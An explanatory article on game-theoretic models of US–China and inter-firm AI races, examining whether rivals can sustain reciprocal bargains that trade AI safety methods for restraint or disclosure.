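# Reciprocal and conditional sharing of AI safety methods between rivals in repeated race games

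## The race, the safety transfer and the terms of a bargain

In an AI race, rivals each try to build or deploy more capable AI systems before the others do. The race here is between two states, usually the United States and China. The state ahead is the leader and the state behind is the laggard. Speed gives each an advantage in arms, trade and influence, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Each would be safer if the other's systems were safer, yet neither wants to help the other win. The question is whether two states that must deal with each other repeatedly can strike a bargain over safety that both would keep.

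In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers for a state that races: its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI systems. The third danger is new, and the rivals share it, because an AI system that escapes control in one country also threatens the other. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so part of the race may depend on what each government believes about the other.

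Rivals race toward a disaster that would hit them too mostly because each keeps the whole gain from its own speed and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works this out for three AI companies. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and about 4 percent under the limit, though Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario rather than estimating it. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. These numbers don't apply to states, but states probably have the same incentive to race.

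*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of the race. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works; if the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster worth 0. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e, the enmity, runs from 0 (teams don't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). The teams choose only once. If there are n teams and none knows any capability, even its own, each picks safety of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. Two teams at full enmity with μ = 1 therefore pick 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises to two-thirds if each team knows its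 own capability, or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead divided by e, up to 1, so a team with a narrow lead picks a low level of safety. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, but extra information can raise it, which matters when two states consider an agreement to share information.

### Why help a rival, and why hesitate

A safety transfer means giving a rival knowledge, tools or test results that make its AI systems less likely to cause a disaster. If the rival's disaster would also be yours, you have a selfish reason to make it less likely. In a well-known precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical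 Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar case for AI by comparing it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but still collaborate on safety information because some safety advances confer hardly any competitive edge. The comparison is slightly too favourable to AI, because neither aircraft maker fears that the other's success will leave it at the mercy of a hostile power.

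The transfer can hurt the giver in two ways. First, the safety method may itself make AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to produce outputs that people rate highly, can instil any values the trainer chooses. A test of whether a system can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train a system to help with them. Research into the inner workings of AI models has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

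A rival with safer systems may also choose to move faster. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risk once an activity becomes safer. The commentary uses the image of "seatbelts and brakes" that let the driver go faster, and gives a nuclear example. US policymakers chose not to share permissive action links with Pakistan because they feared that Pakistan, surer of its control over launch, would keep its weapons at higher readiness and so raise the total risk.

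Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show how risk compensation can turn a safety gain into a loss. In their model, two states compete to be first to use a risky technology. In each period a state either waits or deploys some version of it. A more powerful version gives a better chance of winning and a higher chance of causing a disaster, while waiting may bring knowledge that makes a given level of power safer. A disaster costs each side 1, losing costs e and winning costs nothing. Take e = 0.3, a fairly mild rivalry, and assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of play that is stable:

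- If an all-out attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states go all out at every stage.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard stays out unless it catches up.
- Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy a tamer version.

A transfer that cut the risk of an all-out attempt from 21 percent to 16 percent would lead both states to abandon caution and go all out, making the race more dangerous. A much larger cut would still make the race safer. So would even a small cut between bitter enemies, because they are more likely to be going all out already and so have no caution to abandon. The paper therefore advises that it can be better to withhold a safety result until further work can reduce the risk substantially.

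Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a closely related model, built by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others, in which a giver has less reason to worry. According to the announcement, competition can cancel out the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough, but a net rise in risk is an edge case that needs restrictive assumptions and is very unlikely in practice. Some of the disagreement may arise because the states in Stafford and colleagues' model have only two or three versions of the technology to choose from, so a small change in risk can tip them from one to the next. Both models are theoretical, and neither measures how states respond to safer AI. A reasonable giver would expect to get back less than the raw safety gain, possibly nothing, and would keep some fear of ending up worse off, which is a good reason to ask for something in return.

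### Restraint and disclosure

In a conditional arrangement, each side's next step depends on what it has seen the other do. A state that offers a safety transfer can attach two quite different conditions to it.

The first is restraint. The rival develops or deploys AI more slowly, or leaves some capability alone, even when going ahead would benefit it in the short run. This directly answers the worry about risk compensation, since the rival promises not to use what it gains from the safety method to go faster. The giver would mostly monitor hardware and large, expensive events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a staged plan for a treaty, would have states track AI chips, and would have the United States and China notify each other before training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Restraint is hard to verify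 because it is the absence of something. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and a state could leave every chip where it promised and still achieve a breakout, a secret advance made while the other side holds back, by improving its algorithms.

The second is disclosure, in which the rival hands over its own safety information, such as incident reports, test results or methods. The same treaty plan includes annual confidential disclosures about high-consequence AI systems, excluding the algorithms and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). RAND regards incident reporting as one of the safer subjects for US-Chinese exchange, and notes that all three of China's existing AI regulations require some form of it. ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments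 agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

If the rival discloses safety information in return, the giver can at least read the report and try out the method. It is much harder for the giver to tell whether the report is true, and harder still to tell whether the rival left out its worst incident. Disclosure alone doesn't slow the rival down, but it appeals to the giver because the knowledge may make the giver's own systems safer.

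Both conditions depend on verification, which is how one side checks that the other is keeping its promises. Checks can fail by being slow or wrong. The detection lag is the time between a breach and its discovery by the other side. A false alarm is a signal of a breach that did not happen.

### The keep-or-break game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a one-shot game, the players choose once and never meet again. An equilibrium (strictly, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes an equilibrium stable, but it can still be bad for every player.

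Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed on some exchange of safety help for restraint or disclosure. Each then either keeps the bargain or breaks it, without knowing what the other is about to do. Breaking might mean pocketing the other's safety methods while sending nothing useful back, or promising to go slowly and then racing in secret. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B keeps | B breaks |
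|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the bargain, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking it whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both break it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. Promises made beforehand don't help, because the table includes no penalty for breaking them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

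The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a government would gain by cheating on an AI safety deal. In a single play, only their order matters. Each side does best when it alone breaks the deal, second best when both keep it, third best when both break it, and worst when it alone keeps it.

Whether a real race has that order depends on how bad the shared disaster is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show this in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model of two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can stand in for people at most economic and military tasks. Each country develops it at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to get there receives A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates,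 both lose c because of the added risk. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and the result is the prisoner's dilemma again. If c is 3, a country wants to accelerate only if it expects its rival to. Then going slowly together and racing are both equilibria, and the task is to reassure each side that the other will go slowly. The keep-or-break table assumes the harder case, in which each side is tempted to cheat even when the other cooperates.

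A repeated game is a model in which the same players face a similar choice many times and can react to past moves. AI development is more like this than like a one-off choice, since new models, training runs and safety results keep coming. Repetition lets a player make its behaviour depend on the other's record. For example, a player using a trigger strategy cooperates until it sees a breach, then punishes the other player. Under a grim trigger the punishment is permanent, while under milder versions it lasts for a time and cooperation then resumes. In the keep-or-break game, a state that breaks the bargain against a grim trigger gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, when it could have had 3 in every round. If that prospect deters both states, the bargain is self-enforcing, meaning that each state keeps it because it does better by keeping it than by breaking it, without an outside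 authority to compel either of them.

Whether the prospect is enough depends on how much weight a player gives to later rounds. This weight is the effective discount factor, which is the player's patience multiplied by the chance that there is a next round. If a government values a payoff next round at 95 percent of the same payoff today, and sees an 80 percent chance that the race will still be open by then, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so a payoff of 3 next round is worth 2.28 now. In an AI race, the chance of a next round may be the more troubling factor. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that may arrive in any round and end the game, so a government that expects it soon has little future payoff to lose.

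There is some evidence that people in a race respond to each other's past choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that unsafe choices in a simplified AI race depended on the history of play and on who was ahead. Participants' measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict those choices once the analysis controlled for both factors. However, the risk in that experiment fell only on the player who took it.

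The keep-or-break table leaves out two features of a real safety transfer. The first is shared risk. An accident in B can ruin A regardless of which state kept the bargain, so a state that punishes its rival by withholding safety help also increases the danger to itself. The second is that a state cannot take back a safety method it has taught its rival. In the table, every round starts afresh, and a state that stops cooperating stops contributing. In a real transfer, it can threaten to withhold only methods it has not yet shared.

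## Testing whether repetition can hold a bargain together

Suppose that state B uses a grim trigger in the keep-or-break game, and write δ for A's effective discount factor. Always keeping the bargain is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) to A today. Breaking it now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a cheat gains in the round of the breach, and the denominator is that gain plus the 2 the cheat loses in each later round. A bigger temptation raises the minimum δ, and a harsher punishment lowers it.

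If a government has a patience of 0.95 and sees a 10 percent chance each round that the race will end, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Keeping the bargain is then worth 20.7, and breaking it is worth 10.9. If the chance of an ending is 50 percent, the factor falls to 0.475 and breaking the bargain is worth slightly more than keeping it (5.9 against 5.7). The break-even chance is about 47 percent. These results depend on the illustrative payoffs. If cheating yielded 15 instead of 5, even the government with a factor of 0.855 would cheat.

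The length of a round, meaning the time it takes to see what the rival did and react, also matters. If the race has a 50 percent chance of ending each year, a state that can react only once a year has a factor of 0.475 per round. A state with the same patience and forecast that can react every three months has a factor of about 0.83 per round.

### The last round and the final prize

Suppose both governments know that the race will end after round ten. In round ten they have no future cooperation to protect, so both break the bargain. In round nine each knows that the other will break the bargain in round ten whatever it does, so neither has a reason to hold back in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the bargain never starts. Abraham and colleagues note that accelerating in every round is therefore the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known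 end. Uncertainty about the end protects the bargain, because another round might always follow.

AI races have a second problem, which is that the end may bring a very large prize. Abraham and colleagues add this to their model by letting AGI fail to arrive in each round with probability p. While the race goes on, each country earns an interim return from ordinary AI progress: C if both hold back, D if both accelerate and F if it accelerates alone. When AGI arrives, the prizes A and B and the shared cost c apply as in the one-shot version. A grim trigger keeps both countries at the normal pace when

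c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the cheat's loss from a breach, which includes the added risk of disaster and the better interim returns it gives up for the rest of the race. The right side is its immediate gain, which is a better chance at the prize if AGI arrives this round and a higher interim return if it doesn't.

With the keep-or-break payoffs (C = 3, D = 1, F = 5) and the earlier values for the prize (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25, c = 1), the bargain holds if p is above 0.5. If the gap between first and second place is ten times as large, p must be above about 0.77. The bargain depends on the trigger, because if each country had to pick one pace and stick to it whatever its rival did, holding back would not be an equilibrium at these payoffs for any value of p.

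Abraham and colleagues keep p, the chance of AGI arriving each round, fixed, but they point out that it may rise as knowledge accumulates, which would make late cheating attractive. With the larger prize, the bargain survives when p is 10 percent and fails once it reaches 30 percent. Two governments could therefore keep their word for years and still have good reason to break it near the finish. If both can foresee the round in which that will happen, that round acts much like a known last round, and the bargain unravels backward from it.

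### What the folk theorem promises

People often cite the folk theorem as the reason to expect cooperation in repeated games. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published the standard version in 1986. Roughly stated, the theorem is that if players are patient enough and see each other's moves, any pattern of play can be sustained in equilibrium if it gives each player a higher average payoff than the lowest the others can force on it. In the keep-or-break game, that lowest payoff is 1 per round, because a state can always get at least 1 by breaking the bargain.

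Keeping the bargain in every round is an equilibrium for patient states, but so is breaking it in every round, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. It also allows lopsided deals. Suppose A always keeps the bargain and the two sides agree that B may break it in one round out of four. A averages 2.25 and B averages 3.5. Both are above 1, so sufficiently patient states could sustain this deal too, and a leader and a laggard could argue for a long time over which deal to adopt. Real governments may not be patient enough to sustain either one. The standard theorem also assumes that the same game repeats every round, which does not fit a race that one side may win.

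### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Many writers on the AI race dispute the keep-or-break table's assumption that each side is tempted to cheat on a cooperative rival. They think the race is a trust game, or stag hunt, in which a state races only if it expects its rival to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes two people who disagree with its position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that falling months behind on AGI could mean staying behind permanently, and that "breakout" is too easy for any arms control deal to be stable. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a state can build a bomb without using it, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. In Ash's view, a state that held back could not retaliate after its rival had succeeded, so restraint makes sense only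 if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

The post replies with a calculation. Let q be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, W the value of winning safely, and D the harm from losing control, and let the outcome where nobody builds be worth 0. If the rival holds back, building has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD. Building is therefore worse than holding back when q is greater than W/(W + D). If losing control is as bad as winning safely is good, the threshold is 50 percent, which is Ash's figure. If losing control is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race to a rival because a state can't lose the race while its rival holds back.

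The worse losing is, though, the more a state needs to trust its rival. With W = 1, D = 9 and q = 20 percent, the game is a trust game. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 percent confident. Aschenbrenner's fear of a secret breakout is therefore a serious objection even if the race is a trust game, because it gives a state reason to doubt its rival, and doubt is enough to start a race.

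In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a trust game. They start from an assumption common among people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that saw the project coming might attack the data centres before it was complete. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overturn democracy at home. Given these dangers, they argue, each state should strongly prefer mutual restraint and need only modest confidence that the other will hold back. They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same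 is above one in nine, so even quite imperfect verification could be enough.

This result depends mostly on the wide margin, which comes from illustrative numbers. Katzke and Futerman also give an example with the opposite result. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it would go ahead if it thought the two outcomes equally bad.

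A leader and a laggard may not even be in the same position. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent, while a winner that paused causes none. They measure the cost of catastrophe in units of the value of winning safely. With a winner-takes-all prize and fairly little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give the following results for two evenly matched states:

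- If the cost is below about 1.6, both race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game.
- If it is higher still, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state has enough of a lead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, then for costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world "subversion". The leader can't get the laggard to pause by promising to pause itself, because the laggard already expects that and races anyway. The leader would have to offer something else or make racing less attractive.

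A third possibility is what game theorists call a deadlock, in which both sides would rather race together than hold back together, so they have no bargain to make. Each round of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has this structure, because two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as the risk of disaster builds up. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety earns more once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. A government that judges the race by the next quarter's results could therefore see a deadlock and miss a bargain that would benefit it in the long run.

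Whether a race is a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on how likely and how severe leaders think a disaster would be, and these beliefs can differ between governments and change within one. In a trust game, a government gains nothing by cheating on a restrained rival even once, so a grim trigger holds however little the governments value future rounds, and repetition helps mainly because a record of restraint builds confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of losing future cooperation has to deter cheating. Someone designing an arrangement should plan for the prisoner's dilemma, because terms that deter a tempted rival will also hold with one that only needs reassurance.

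### When retaliation cannot reach the prize

Reciprocity usually does well in repeated games, but it adds nothing in one of the best-known models of an AI race. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two developers race through a fixed number of steps. In each round, a developer either plays safe, paying a cost and moving at speed 1, or plays unsafe, paying nothing and moving at a higher speed, s. The two split a small benefit every round in proportion to speed, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A developer that is always unsafe suffers a disaster with probability p and loses everything.

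Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional one that starts safe and then copies the other developer's previous move. They simulate a population of 100 players, who tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium, and see which strategy spreads.

When the prize is large and the race is short, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But safe play tends to displace unsafe play only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, everyone would do better if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. The second threshold is the same for the conditional and always-safe strategies.

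The reason is easiest to see if we consider only the prize and assume that a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer shares the prize equally with another safe one and gets nothing against an unsafe one, which finishes first. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and half of it against another unsafe one. It also finishes s times as fast and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. A safe developer therefore gains more per round on average when 1/2 > (1 − p) × s × 3/2, which gives the threshold.

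A conditional developer changes none of these terms. It plays safe in the first round and then speeds up, but by then the rival is ahead and still wins the whole prize. The retaliation only reduces the rival's share of the small benefits along the way. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, state that adding a conditional strategy does not make outcomes safer.

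Reciprocity helps when the race is long enough for the small benefits to outweigh the prize. With the values that Han and colleagues mainly use, and no outside party catching unsafe developers, conditional safety tends to displace unsafe play once p exceeds 25 percent, compared with 64 percent for unconditional safety. If the disaster also wipes out the other developer's gains, which is closer to a race between two states, the thresholds rise to 50 and 74 percent, so reciprocity keeps some of its advantage.

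The 2020 paper finds two measures that work in a short race, both of which change developers' speed. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival down, even if it slows itself by the same amount. It can also give up some of its own speed to speed up other safe developers, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. In one example with s = 1.5, a reward that adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's lowers the threshold from 78 to 44 percent. However, the rewarding strategy never becomes common, because safe developers that accept rewards and give none do better. A state that rewards restraint with useful knowledge could have the same problem, unless it makes the next reward conditional on getting something back.

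These are models of imitation in a population, so only the head start carries over to a race between two governments. If one undetected burst of speed can settle the race, a promise to respond in kind deters very little.

### Pacing against a shared danger

Retaliation looks much more powerful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models when two rival firms would slow AI development without a government forcing them to. The paper was published in September 2026, the month in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing development so that safety work can catch up.

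Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a shared hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard never falls as the gap between the frontier and the threshold widens, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

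Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is greater than β, so both firms profit when they advance equally. If the firms are equally capable, "pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold. If one is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides how long to keep advancing before it waits.

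Their first theorem compares the danger of racing with two cutoffs. They measure the danger by the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it actually is. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profit that two firms give up when they slow down together. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth that one firm gives up when it slows down against a rival that never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

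- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium based only on the current state of the race has level firms pacing forever. Both firms would rather race together than pace together, so this is a deadlock.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Strictly between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, so this is a trust game.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

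In one of their examples from the middle region, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm starts with a small lead. If it races, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows to the safe pace until its rival draws level, and both then race, it gets 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for a short spell of safety. So it races. But slowing down would be worth about 0.370 if the rival switched to the safe pace on drawing level, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do then.

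Firms that can react to the whole history of the race can use a grim trigger, in which both pace until either departs from the path, and then both race for good. According to their Proposition 3, two firms that are level can pace forever in equilibrium if and only if, at every capability level they would pass through, each gets at least as much from pacing together as from racing together. In the example, pacing together from the threshold is worth 0.4 and racing together 0.345, so the condition holds.

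The keep-or-break game had a more demanding test because a cheat there gained for one full round at its rival's expense. Here the rival immediately sees and responds to the change of speed, so a cheat never gets that round. Patience still matters, but only through its effect on the values of pacing and racing. The result depends heavily on firms seeing each other's changes promptly, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms' progress stays hidden until deployment.

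Proposition 3 also requires that the hazard never rise above (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. A firm that answers a breach by racing adds to a danger it shares, and if the danger were too great, it would prefer to back down. Within this limit, racing is a firm's best reply to a racing rival, so the threat to race is credible.

Firms also race if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because they would lose too much growth and remain exposed to the hazard while waiting for safety to catch up. Both would have paced if they had started closer to the threshold, so such a bargain is easier to reach early.

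Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments probably care more than firms about the deaths and destruction in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting such losses would make pacing easier to support. But the race in their model has no finish line, so a firm that falls behind earns less for a time and can catch up if the leader waits. In Han and colleagues' model, a firm that falls behind loses the whole prize. States that expect a decisive winner therefore have less reason to rely on Proposition 3 than states that expect a long competition.

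### What faster safety progress would do

Neither firm in this model can influence how fast the safety threshold rises, so Fudenberg and Koh don't study safety transfers. Their Proposition 1 still helps to show what a transfer might do, because it covers changes in that rate. Faster safety progress favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, which on its own would encourage racing, but it also lets a firm grow almost as fast by pacing, and this second effect is at least as strong as the first. A lower hazard at every distance above the threshold instead favours racing.

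A transferred method would raise the threshold if it made a more capable system fully safe. If it instead made an unsafe system less likely to cause a disaster, as better containment would, it would lower the hazard above the threshold. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their example, in which the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

| Case | Effective hazard | Cutoffs | Equilibria |
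|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (g = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Safety progress at g = 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.4 and 0.8 | Racing and pacing |
| Safety progress at g = 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.3 and 0.6 | Pacing; racing drops out |
| g = 0.5, hazard halved | 0.54 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| g = 0.5, hazard cut by 60 percent | 0.45 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing; lasting pacing drops out |

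The last row is another case of risk compensation. Two firms that were pacing along the threshold faced no danger. Once the hazard is cut by 60 percent, they race, and the danger they face grows as they move away from the threshold. Stafford and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model, which makes it more credible that a partial safety gain can backfire. A giver should therefore prefer to share methods that let more capable systems run safely, and should ask for restraint in return for methods that only lessen the consequences of going too fast. Real methods won't always fit neatly into one group.

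Faster safety progress doesn't guarantee pacing either. Fudenberg and Koh show that even if safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities can, racing remains an equilibrium when the hazard rises slowly enough. A single transfer is also unlikely to change the rate of safety progress for long. It would act more like a one-time jump in the threshold, bringing safety closer to the frontier without changing the cutoffs. That could still be valuable if the two sides were so far ahead of safety that waiting for it no longer seemed worthwhile.

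The model also gives both firms the same threshold, so safety progress by either one protects both equally, whereas two states would each have their own threshold. A transfer from the leader would raise the laggard's threshold and let it move faster without added danger, which would narrow the lead. The leader would have to weigh that loss against the lower risk of a disaster in the laggard's systems.

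## Trading safety knowledge for restraint

Helping a rival with safety may narrow a leader's lead, so the leader has good reason to ask for restraint in return. The closest formal model of that trade is in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). In the model, the leader shares part of what it knows about AI, and the laggard stays out of the race for the most powerful systems. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't building weapons.

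### One period of the race

Two states each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts G units ahead. At some level of knowledge a state reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, but neither state knows where that level is. Each unit that nobody has discovered before has the same probability, θ, of being the breakthrough. A period has four steps:

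1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research discovers one unit of knowledge with probability ν. Independently of that, its research causes a failure with probability φ. A failure might be an accident, or a new technology that turns out to be easy to misuse.
3. Both states see the discoveries and failures, and learn whether either has reached the breakthrough.
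4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Both states lose λ from each failure, whichever of them caused it. Knowledge the laggard receives carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried it out.

Knowledge benefits its holders in every later period, even after the race ends. If only the leader holds a unit of knowledge, the leader gets α per period and the laggard gets nothing; if both hold it, each gets α/2. Sharing a unit therefore moves α/2 per period from the leader to the laggard. The first state to reach the breakthrough gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. Both states discount the next period by the same factor, δ.

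### The bargain

If neither state responds to what the other has done, they usually race. Either both do research until one reaches the breakthrough, or one falls too far behind and drops out.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, which keeps the gap at G. When it reaches the breakthrough, it shares nothing. A grim trigger enforces the deal by ending the sharing and returning both to racing permanently if the laggard does any research or the leader makes an ordinary discovery and shares nothing.

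The leader gains the certainty of finishing first, and the laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is trying out new technology. But only the laggard restrains itself. It accepts that it will lose the race and incur κ from then on, while the leader continues at full speed. The model also leaves out loss of control. Failures do limited damage, and the breakthrough harms only the loser. The results are therefore much more relevant to how a leader might get a rival out of the race than to how anyone might slow the leader down.

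### Why the gap matters

In Stafford and Trager's main example, research succeeds with probability 0.4 per period (ν), and each new discovery has a 0.1 probability of being the breakthrough (θ). Each state that does research causes expected damage of 0.25 per period (λ times φ) to itself and the same amount to its rival. A unit of knowledge yields 0.9 per period in total (α). After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period (τ) and the loser loses 4 (κ). The discount factor (δ) is 0.95.

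A payment of 1 in every later period is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 now, so a shared unit, which pays 0.45 per period, is worth 8.55 to the laggard. In each period of the deal, the laggard can expect:

- a gain of 0.4 × 0.9 × 8.55 = 3.08 from shared knowledge
- a loss of 0.25 from the leader's failures
- a loss of 0.4 × 0.1 × 4 × 19 = 3.04 from the chance that the leader reaches the breakthrough.

In total, the laggard loses about 0.21 per period. The race continues to the next period with probability 0.96, so the whole deal is worth −0.21/(1 − 0.96 × 0.95), or about −2.4, to the laggard. Racing may be even worse for it.

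The same method gives the other values in the table. Each is a gain or loss compared with a world where nobody learns anything more. The leader's values apply just after an ordinary discovery, when the leader must either share an older unit or refuse and start a race.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Laggard breaks the deal |
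| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Both keep it |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader breaks it |

Both sides want the deal only at a gap of two, where the leader prefers it by just 3 percent. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good chance of winning and won't give that up for a flow of older knowledge. At a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its knowledge, and it also refuses at every larger gap.

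When the penalty for losing falls from κ = 4 to κ = 1, the leader refuses to share at every gap, and the two race. The laggard is now willing to concede even at a gap of one, where it gets 23.5 from the deal and 21.0 from racing. But the leader has less to fear from losing, so at that gap it gets 27.9 by refusing and still only 26.8 by sharing.

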